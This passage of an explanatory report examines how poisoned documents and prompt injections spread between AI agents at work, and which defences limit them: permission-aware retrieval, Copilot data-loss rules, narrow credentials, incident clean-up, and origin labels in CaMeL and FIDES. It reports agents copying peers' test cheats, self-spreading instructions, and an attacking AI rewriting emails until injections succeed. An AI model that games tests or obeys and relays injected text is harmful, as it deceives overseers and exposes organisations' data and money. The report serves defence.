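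Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, in which every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. He planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. He also planted honest agents. After three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated reached 30% where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

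The result is relevant because most companies test their AI systems one at a time, and a model that behaves well alone may behave differently after reading other agents' work. But unlike the text in an injection test, the neighbouring agents' code contained no hidden orders and served no outsider's purpose. It showed a working method, so copying it helped the agent finish its own task, whereas copying a vendor's bank details helps only the vendor. The 44% therefore does not measure the chance that an office assistant passes on a poisoned paragraph.

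The effect also had limits. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate cheat successfully.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it cheated anyway. Marking a poisoned document as bad may likewise not be enough if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected code would have stopped the spread.

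Something similar has happened outside a planned experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. The foundation cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread this way, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### The arithmetic of spread

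Whether copies multiply or die out depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces on average:

new carriers per carrier = later AI uses of the file × chance of obeying × chance of copying, given obedience

Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease the reproduction number. Above one, the number of carriers tends to grow. Below one, it tends to shrink. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation:

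| Hypothetical file | Later AI uses | Chance of obeying | Chance of copying, given obedience | New carriers per carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report, weak model | 10 | 40% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Quarterly report, strong model | 10 | 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Minor contract, weak model | 2 | 40% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Company-wide template, strong model | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |

In the first row, one infected report leads on average to two more, then four, then eight. In the second, it leads on average to a third of a new carrier, so most infected reports would produce none. The last row shows that a good model does not protect a file that everybody reuses. A company can also lower the first factor by finding and deleting infected files sooner, because a file deleted after a week has fewer later uses than one that stays in a shared folder for years.

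An average also hides how unevenly infections spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed 318 infected agents through 12 simulated outbreaks and found that 53% never infected another agent, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. If documents follow the same pattern, a company should first protect the few templates and reports that many others draw on. The average number of new infections per infected agent fell below one as the simulation ran out of uninfected agents, so an early growth rate cannot continue indefinitely.

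*AgentWorm* (2026) uses a simpler version of this arithmetic. It multiplies five contacts per agent by the rate at which attacks on each model succeed, which gives 4.2 for the most compliant model and 2.0 for the least. It then states that any value above one "guarantees" an outbreak, which is true of an equation that tracks only averages. A real chain that starts with one file can still die out by chance, and if half of all carriers infect nobody, many chains would end at the first step.

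### Why a benchmark rate is not a rate per hop

FrontierBreach measures whether an attacker achieved a particular aim, such as stealing data, with attacks that specialists designed. It does not measure whether the model also wrote a working copy of the poisoned text into a new file, so its 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 should not be used in the formula as the chance of obeying. A model might refuse to send data to a stranger but copy what looks like a routine notice, or the reverse.

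The text also has to reach the model, which Morris II often failed to do, and people may delete it on the way.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a rate per hop. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested. The researchers paired an infected agent with a clean one, let them exchange messages, and then erased everything except the agents' files. Newly infected agents then met other clean agents, and this was repeated for several generations. If an agent infects a share *p* of those it meets, the infection tends to grow once each agent meets more than 1/*p* others.

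The infection rate depended heavily on where the agent had saved the text. When the text was in the file that supplies an agent's standing instructions, 55% of meetings led to a new infection, so two meetings per agent would be enough for the number of infections to grow. When it was in any other file, the rate was 17%, and growth would take about six meetings per agent. Agents that had saved the text in these other files usually didn't mention it. The higher rate for standing instructions fits Unit 42's demonstration, in which the summary also became part of those instructions.

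When agents passed on an idea in their own words, it often became milder within a few hops, but they kept passing on the milder version. The infection rate stayed fairly steady for texts that included instructions to copy them word for word.

Models differed widely here too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely, even against new texts the researchers designed to overcome the warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for such texts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one.

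The warning is easy enough to add that any company could try it. It may do less against false statements that models relay without being instructed to spread them. The formula leaves out those cases because it counts only models that obey instructions.

### Can training solve the problem?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that training may never remove agents' vulnerability to prompt injection. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email may contain no hidden command. Whether the refund is legitimate depends on whether the approval is real, and the agent may have no way to check.

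They support this with a short proof. Suppose an honest request and an attack look identical to the agent, even after every check it can make. The agent must then act with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to one. Training can change *p*, but lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

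The proof is sound but conditional, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not show that such identical pairs exist in every workplace. A reliable check, such as a phone call to the department head about the refund, can also remove the ambiguity.

Their experiments show how an attacker can exploit the ambiguity. Ordinary emails that falsely claimed an assistant had permission to reply succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases. Another AI then rewrote the emails using feedback, making up to 15 attempts in each of three parallel runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 without further changes in 63.3% of cases.

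This is strong evidence that a low score on fixed attacks can be falsely reassuring. But the attacking AI knew the assistant's standing instructions and received an analysis of every failure, advantages few outside attackers would have. Success also meant only that the assistant sent an unauthorized email, which is usually less serious than an unauthorized payment.

Rates are falling, though not for every developer. On FrontierBreach, OpenAI's rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, Grok's from 91.4% for version 4.5 to 33.3% for version 4.7, and Meta's from 38.6% for Muse Spark 1.1 to 15.2% for Muse Wonder. Moonshot's rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested older models than these, so their 96.7% may be out of date.

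The two positions are compatible, because a model can learn to reject nearly every attack that differs from honest text and still have no defence against one that does not differ. Despite the proof, a drop from 33.3% to 7.6% could be enough to stop an outbreak, since it would cut the number of new carriers by more than three quarters if obedience per hop fell in proportion.

How much training can help therefore depends on the kind of poison. An honest contract has no reason to tell an AI to copy a paragraph and change a supplier's bank details, so a model can learn to reject that instruction without rejecting much honest text. But honest contracts sometimes state that the buyer has completed a security review, so a model has little basis for recognising a false statement of that kind. Fei and colleagues similarly proved that any system judging by the text alone can refuse forged records more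 often than genuine ones only to the extent that the two differ.

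## Access control, data segregation and clean-up

Some attacks succeeded against every model on FrontierBreach, so a company also has to limit what its AI can reach and change when an attack succeeds. The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its present task needs. Security engineers have followed it for decades, and government agencies now apply it to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

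The guidance includes a hypothetical case similar to the contract example in the first section. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

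An agent that pays suppliers is not low-risk, so a company that followed the advice strictly would not have one. Many companies will want one anyway and will need the more detailed controls.

### Searching with the user's own permissions

An office AI assistant searches an index of the company's documents. In permission-aware retrieval, the index also records who may open each document. When an employee asks a question, the system searches only the documents she may open, or discards the others before passing any to the model. Because the model never receives the other files, no wording can make it reveal them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends permission-aware retrieval in its 2025 Top 10 for applications built on language models.

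Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way. But security experts say employees often have permission to see far more than they need (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). For example, somebody may have shared a folder with the whole company years ago to save time. Few colleagues would have come across it, but Copilot can find it by subject, and so can an attacker whose instructions Copilot follows.

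Suppose an employee can open 50,000 files but uses only 500 in her work. Removing her access to the rest would cut the number of files that an attack through her Copilot could expose by 99%. The remaining 500 may well include the files most worth stealing, so the benefit may be smaller than the percentage suggests.

The system should also check permissions at every request, because they change. In another invented case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on permission decisions it stored when it started, and an attacker uses them to reach customers' accounts. An index that updates its permission lists once a day has a milder form of the same problem.

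### Why a poisoned file passes every read check

Correctly set read permissions protect secrecy, but they don't keep poisoned text out of an assistant's answers. They stop a trainee's assistant from opening payroll files, but not from opening a poisoned template that the trainee is supposed to read. An attacker would prefer a file that everybody may open, because more assistants can retrieve it.

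Write access therefore matters too. An attacker only has to fool one employee who can edit the folder of contract templates, or take over one such employee's account, and has far fewer chances to do so if three employees can edit it instead of 2,000.

Write permissions also leave a gap, because the system checks who saves a file but not who wrote the text in it. The employee in Måløy's Word example was authorized to save her infected report. A company therefore also needs someone to approve a document as source material before its AI systems use it.

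Organizations usually segregate documents by keeping them in separate stores. Vendor documents, attachments and downloads go into an incoming store. Templates, policies and checked supplier information go into an approved store, and the assistants that prepare important work search only there. Before moving a document to the approved store, a person checks it for hidden text, confirms any claim it makes about the company itself, and records where it came from. SharePoint has a content-approval setting that hides a new file from ordinary readers until an approver accepts it.

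The rule has to cover summaries as well. If a procurement officer can paste an AI summary of an unapproved contract into an approved folder, the vendor's words enter that folder unchecked. An approver can also miss a false statement that looks ordinary.

Approval takes time, and an officer who needs an answer today may upload the contract to whatever assistant is available. It seems best to keep the approved store small and start with the few files that many other files draw on.

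### Restricting Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 offers several of these controls, but each leaves something out:

| Control | What it keeps from Copilot | What Copilot can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own permissions | Files the user cannot open | Everything that colleagues have shared too widely |
| Restricted Content Discovery | SharePoint sites that an administrator selects | Email, and files the user owns or recently opened |
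| Sensitivity label with a data-loss rule | The contents of labelled emails and documents | Unlabelled files, and the titles of labelled ones |
| Rule against outside email | Messages from senders outside the company | Outsiders' files, and probably their emails once a colleague forwards them |

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that Microsoft software can recognise. The label alone may not keep a file out of Copilot. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) advises administrators to check which usage rights the label grants, and whether a data-loss rule applies the label to Copilot, before they promise the legal department anything. Administrators write these rules in Purview, Microsoft's software for managing sensitive data.

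Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the rule should work. The author sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal message but could not disclose the contents. So the rule hides a message's contents but not its existence, and a title such as "Leeds office closure" would give away most of the secret. Bertram lists citations, titles and user-uploaded files as remaining leaks.

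Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that the rules blocking Copilot from processing labelled files would apply wherever the files are stored, including on the user's own computer. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), a control planned for January 2027 will keep files and emails that Purview has classified as sensitive out of the Cowork agent's answers, even if nobody has labelled them.

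These rules all protect secrets. A vendor's poisoned contract need not contain any, so it passes.

The rule against outside email is different because it keeps untrusted text away from the model. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes the preview version, in which an administrator chooses which employees the rule covers. For those employees, Copilot no longer cites, summarises or draws on email from outside the company.

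The rule is off by default, and general release is due in February 2027. It compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains and does not inspect the message, so an email from a colleague's hijacked account gets through. Because it also blocks email from legitimate vendors, a company could reasonably turn it on for payroll staff and leave it off for the sales team.

Restricted Content Discovery hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. Microsoft designed it for sensitive sites, but a company could also use it for the site where vendor documents arrive. It makes an exception for files a user owns or has recently opened, which weakens this use because the officer who uploaded the contract is the person most likely to ask Copilot about it.

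### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

The data-loss rule failed in early 2026. From 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential. In an advisory dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected, according to Office365ITPros. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

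The reports were right that Copilot had read confidential emails, but some overstated the exposure. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) described Copilot presenting protected content "to anyone who asked", but also included Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. Microsoft's statement is plausible because the drafts and sent messages in a mailbox normally belong to the person using it.

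The failure still mattered because companies use these rules to keep some material out of AI systems even when the user may read it. If someone had attacked through Copilot at the time, they could have reached the labelled emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably include the earlier emails in a thread, so some incoming mail was probably exposed too.

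TechInformed noted that Microsoft's public notices did not give the number of organisations or emails affected, or the date the fault began. The "month" in the headlines is therefore counted from the first complaints, and the fault could have lasted longer.

Permissions and labels are separate layers, and in this case the permissions still worked when the labels failed. A company can test the labels itself by repeating the Project Bunny experiment with an email in each folder, and can repeat the test after major updates. The test takes a few minutes and would have found the fault here.

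### A narrow credential for each task

An agent uses credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, to access other systems. If an agent has to update one ticket, its credential can be limited to that ticket and expire after perhaps ten minutes, rather than giving it permanent access to all tickets. An attacker who controls the agent then has only the same limited access.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended in August 2026 that each AI agent have its own identity, with credentials limited to the task and short-lived where possible (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). This interim advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. The agency counts keys, permissions granted to other services and logged-in sessions as part of the blast radius. A separate identity also lets investigators see which agent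 did what.

Software has to enforce these limits. A database account that cannot change bank details is a stronger safeguard than a prompt telling the AI never to change them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and the security training organisation SANS regard prompt instructions as suggestions. Both recommend "default-deny", in which the system refuses anything not expressly allowed.

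Limiting an agent's credentials does not help when the attacker wants an action that the agent's task already allows. A finance agent permitted to pay one invoice will still pay it based on a false security clearance.

### One agent reads, another acts

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In the contract example, the reader would open the vendor's contract and fill in a form with the price, the liability limit and the notice period. It would have no other tools. An ordinary program would then check that the price was a number and the notice period a length of time. The actuator, which can update records, would see only the checked form. The hidden paragraph would not fit into any of the form's fields.

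A false answer would still fit the form, though. If the form has a box for "security review complete", that box can be ticked just because the vendor says so. Pandey and Bhujang found a similar weakness when they limited an AI analyst to preset answers. The form should therefore leave out anything the company itself decides, and the actuator should look that up in the security team's own records.

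People who want a summary in full sentences can still have one, because the restriction only needs to apply to text passed to an agent with powerful tools. The restriction also depends on the platform, since ServiceNow's default settings let a reading agent call a more powerful one.

Without this separation, an outsider can use an employee's access. Willison (2025) describes how Cato Networks, a network security vendor, demonstrated this on Atlassian's software. An outsider filed a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee asked an AI tool to handle it. The tool followed the instructions with the employee's access and could copy internal data into the outsider's ticket. The rule that David C endorses would have prevented this by limiting the tool to the outsider's privileges.

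### Links and email

It is harder for an agent to leak data if it cannot contact the outside world. The National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to block an agent's network connections by default and permit only those it needs, using either a list or a "service-aware" proxy. A proxy is a checkpoint that requests pass through, and a service-aware one can examine what a request would make a website do. Such a proxy could have blocked the requests that EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent through permitted Microsoft services.

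A company can let an agent email only internal recipients, or have it draft emails for a person to send. A rule that allows replies to existing correspondents would be weaker, because Morris II spread through such replies.

These blocks can fail, as one did in the ReLeak attacks on Copilot. The National Cyber Security Centre also warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. The blocks also do not prevent a false figure or approval inside the company.

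### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring more approval for more serious actions. Several agents would have to agree on an action of moderate importance, and a person would also have to approve a serious one.

Agreement among agents may add less safety than it seems. An attack that fools one agent 10% of the time would fool three independent agents once in a thousand attempts, but it might fool three copies of the same model nearly 10% of the time.

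People get used to approving an AI agent's requests. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. This does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to expect that the next one is an attack.

An older study of web browsers suggests that people heed some kinds of warning more than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. Asking people for approval can therefore still be useful, but a company should do it rarely, and mainly for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments,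 new administrator roles and email to outsiders.

The request also has to give the approver enough information to judge the change. For example, a request to update a supplier record should give the old and new account numbers, quote the sentence that prompted the change, and name the vendor's contract as its source, rather than just ask "Update supplier record?" For new bank details, the approver should call the vendor on a number already on file, because that check works even when the text has fooled both the model and the approver.

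Monitoring can catch some of what approval misses. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, and the failures may give an early warning. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* that Microsoft has introduced "Guardian Agents", which watch other agents and restrict their access when they stray from their task. Like other AI checkers, a guardian should supplement fixed limits rather than replace them.

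### Asana and Salesloft

Even a company that sets all these controls correctly depends on its suppliers to keep its space on a shared service, called a tenant, separate from those of other customers. In two cases in 2025, data crossed or could have crossed between tenants, though neither case involved a poisoned document.

The first was an accident. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released a connector that let AI assistants work with its customers' data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Because of a bug in the connector, users in one organisation might have been able to see another organisation's projects, tasks and comments. Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the connector offline, and it notified customers on 16 June, according to UpGuard (2025), a security vendor.

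Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers (Security Boulevard, 2025). There was no sign that anybody had exploited it or viewed another organisation's data. Asana reset every connection before restoring the service, and customers had to reconnect by hand, according to SANS's *NewsBites*.

No customer could have prevented this with its own permission settings, because the fault was in the software that kept customers' data separate. A customer could only have limited the harm, by connecting fewer projects or waiting before adopting a new feature. A fault of this kind could also let poisoned text in. If an assistant can read another customer's tasks, text from those tasks can enter its context, even if the two companies have no business relationship. Nobody has reported that this happened at Asana.

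The second case was a theft from Drift, an AI chatbot owned by Salesloft. Many companies put Drift on their websites and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. To make the connection, each company gave Drift an OAuth token, which lets one service act inside another without a password. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, later got into Drift's cloud systems, and stole the tokens.

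According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thief then used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google's researchers knew of at least 700 victims, including the security vendors Palo Alto Networks, Cato Networks and Rubrik. Much of the stolen data came from support tickets, where customers sometimes paste passwords and logs.

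Salesforce had no flaw; it received valid tokens and returned the data they allowed. Short-lived access tokens alone might not have helped, because services like Drift often hold refresh tokens, which they use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, since a chatbot that books sales meetings rarely needs to export every support ticket.

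Restricting where the tokens could be used from might have stopped much of the theft. Most of the internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and Drift would have had no reason to connect through it.

On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August, and two days later it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A customer who mistook the first notice for routine maintenance could have started replacing the passwords in its tickets six days late. Salesloft still did not explain in its September update why it had stored the tokens in that cloud environment, according to CyberScoop.

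The two cases suggest that a company buying AI services should keep a list of every connected service, what it can read and how to cut it off. They also suggest removing passwords from old tickets, because both a thief and a tricked assistant can read any passwords left there.

### Cleaning up after a poisoned file

In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies, CISA and the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents. They run from preparation to recovery and reporting, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. A poisoned document adds a difficulty, because its text may already be in other files, indexes and memories. A company could work in this order:

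1. **Stop reuse.** Move the file out of everything that AI systems search, and keep an isolated copy as evidence. Pause the agents that have read it. A warning on the file is not enough, since the agents in Vaid's experiment copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Replace every key and token that the affected agents could use or read, then try the old ones to confirm that they no longer work. Cline skipped that test, and somebody used its old token.
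3. **Find the derived files.** Trace every summary, ticket, report and record that an AI system produced after reading the file.
4. **Purge indexes and memories.** Delete the stored pieces of text as well as the files, and remove any saved memory that came from them.
5. **Restore clean versions.** Go back to the last version from before the infection, and check it before anybody uses it again.

The third step is usually the hardest. If the assistants log which documents they read for each output, an investigator can list every output that drew on the poisoned file, then everything that drew on those outputs, and so on until nothing new appears. If each file feeds five others, three rounds produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 files to check, and many of them will be clean.

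When the attack copies itself, a text search that includes invisible text can shorten the list of documents to check. If a false statement has been reworded, somebody has to check every document on the list for the claim itself, for example that the security team approved the vendor in March.

Without logs, an investigator has only file dates and people's memories. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging by default and denying agents write access to the logs. In the Salesloft theft, the thief deleted the records of the export jobs but could not alter the separate event logs, so the victims could still find out what had been taken.

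After the Asana fault, customers were advised to search AI-generated summaries as well as logs and delete anything that belonged to another organisation. Companies should do the same for poisoned text, because deleting a source file doesn't delete its summaries. They should also clear their agents' memories, since Radware's attack on ChatGPT could persist after the original email was deleted. This should happen before the agents restart, or they may write the poisoned text into new files.

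Restoring an old version also removes the legitimate edits that people made afterwards. Staff who paste these back in could also paste hidden text, so they should copy the edits as plain text and read the result. A restore cannot reverse some effects of the poisoned text. A company cannot recall an email or a stolen password, and it may not recover a payment. A manager who approved a contract because of a false summary has to review that decision.

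Often a company notices a strange answer but does not know which document caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a wrong answer reported by a user. The system retrieves the documents that best match the question and has a language model judge whether each one was planted to produce that answer. It sets aside the flagged documents, retrieves more to replace them, and repeats the process.

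*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), a second paper from the same group, describes a system that scores each document on how high it ranked in the search, how closely it matches the question, and how much it influenced the answer. The system then separates documents with suspicious scores from the rest.

Both methods depend on somebody noticing that an answer is wrong, which is unlikely when the answer merely calls a vendor's liability limit "standard". They also search only the documents in the index. If a poisoned contract reached the index as an officer's summary, the methods could identify the summary, but the company would still have to work out that the summary's wording came from the vendor.

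## Labelling text by origin so that poisoned input cannot trigger actions

After an attack, investigators have to work out which summaries drew on the poisoned file. With origin labels, software would record each summary's sources as the AI writes it and could check them before anything acts on the text. In the opening example, the labels would show the finance agent that the security clearance in its digest came from the vendor, even though an employee had filed the ticket.

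CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and FIDES, from Microsoft, are research systems from 2025 that apply this idea to AI agents. Both leave the language model unchanged and surround it with ordinary software that tracks labels and checks actions, so they don't depend on the model to recognise an attack.

### Rules from the 1970s

Both systems draw on much older work. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for military computers that held files at several levels of secrecy. Under their rules, nobody may read a file above their own clearance, and a program working at a secret level may not write to a less secret file, because it could copy secrets there.

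Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect the accuracy of data. In his version, an untrusted program may not write to trusted records, and a program that maintains trusted records may not read untrusted data. Letting a vendor's contract change the company's list of approved suppliers would break Biba's rules.

In 1976 Dorothy Denning arranged such labels in a lattice. In a lattice, any two labels have a "join", which is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. A computer can therefore work out the label for a text made from two others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced FIDES, applies this to whatever a language model writes. If a model summarises texts *x* and *y*, and ℓ stands for a label, then

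ℓ(summary) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔ is the join. In words, a summary takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy of anything that went into it. Trusted ⊔ untrusted gives untrusted, and public ⊔ secret gives secret. A company can also use lists of permitted readers instead of levels of secrecy. Only people on both lists may then read the summary.

Under this rule, one paragraph from a vendor makes the whole summary untrusted, whatever the summary contains. This holds even if the model ignored that paragraph, because it is hard to tell which inputs shaped a model's answer.

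### The contract with labels attached

Suppose the procurement assistant summarises the vendor's contract alongside the company's budget. The contract is untrusted, and the vendor, procurement and finance may read it. The budget is trusted, and only procurement and finance may read it. The summary is therefore untrusted, and only procurement and finance may read it. If the label survives into the ticket and the digest, a company could set these rules for later actions:

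| Later action | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the summary to a finance officer | She may read both sources | Allowed |
| Email the summary to the vendor | The vendor may not read the budget | Blocked |
| Mark the security review as complete | Untrusted text would change a trusted record | Blocked |
| Change the vendor's bank details | The new account number comes from the vendor | Sent for approval |
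| Pay an invoice because the digest lists the vendor as cleared | The decision rests on untrusted text | Sent for approval |
| Pay an invoice that matches a purchase order and the security team's own records | Every input is trusted | Allowed |

These rules would interrupt both versions of the contract attack. The hidden paragraph could not change the bank details without approval, and the false clearance could not complete the review or release a payment by itself. The rules would work however the attack was worded, because the label depends only on where the text came from.

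The last row holds only if the finance agent has not read the digest first. Once untrusted text is in an agent's context, everything the agent writes afterwards is untrusted too, including a payment order that would otherwise have been fine. CaMeL and FIDES try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: a plan written before anyone opens the document

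The idea of using two models comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), he explains how CaMeL builds on his proposal and fixes a flaw in it. His account includes a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

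1. **Planning.** The planner, a language model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. **Fetching.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, a named container that the planner can refer to but not open.
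3. **Reading.** A second, quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no tools.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter labels both results as derived from the notes. Each label records a value's sources and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on an extension of CaMeL.
5. **Checking.** Before the interpreter sends the email, a policy for that tool examines the recipient, the document and their labels, and allows or denies the action. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user.

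If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files. But the hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL addresses this flaw by labelling the address as coming from the notes, so the policy can check its origin.

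The fixed plan also limits what CaMeL can do. It cannot carry out tasks listed in an email if the planner would have to read the list to know what they are.

### FIDES: a planner that can look, at a price

The FIDES planner works one step at a time and sees some of the results as they arrive. FIDES hides a result in a variable only when the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's current label, so trusted data stays visible. The planner may read the variable, but this makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policies then block important actions.

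Instead of reading untrusted text itself, the planner can have a quarantined model answer a limited question about it. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may tell the planner only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting's details in another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading them. A company can allow this because one yes or no gives an attacker very little room for instructions.

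A yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted text can still be false, as when a "security review complete" box is ticked because the vendor said so. A company could therefore use untrusted text to decide whether to create a calendar entry, but not whether to approve a supplier.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES when label checks were off. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

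The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion, weighted by the number of tasks, falls from about 82% to 41% when the basic agent gets label checks, and FIDES raises it to about 52%. The middle column supports the common objection that almost everything ends up untrusted. After reading one outside message, a basic agent can do little else. In travel, the policies allowed many actions even in an untrusted conversation, so hiding the data only made the work harder.

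The policies are meant to block some of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Accounts departments do this routinely, so a person would have to handle those tasks. Other failures came from the model mixing up its variables, and a better model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

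Published completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's designers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have lowered its completion rate. On the banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion rate. The checks evidently account for much of the loss, so a completion rate means little without the settings used.

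CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a different defence, found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median task with GPT-4o.

Newer models lose less performance under the restrictions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL ran without any policies, so these figures include losses from the fixed plan but not any from the checks. All of these results come from benchmarks, and a real office would have messier documents and more tools.

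### When a summary passes between agents or people

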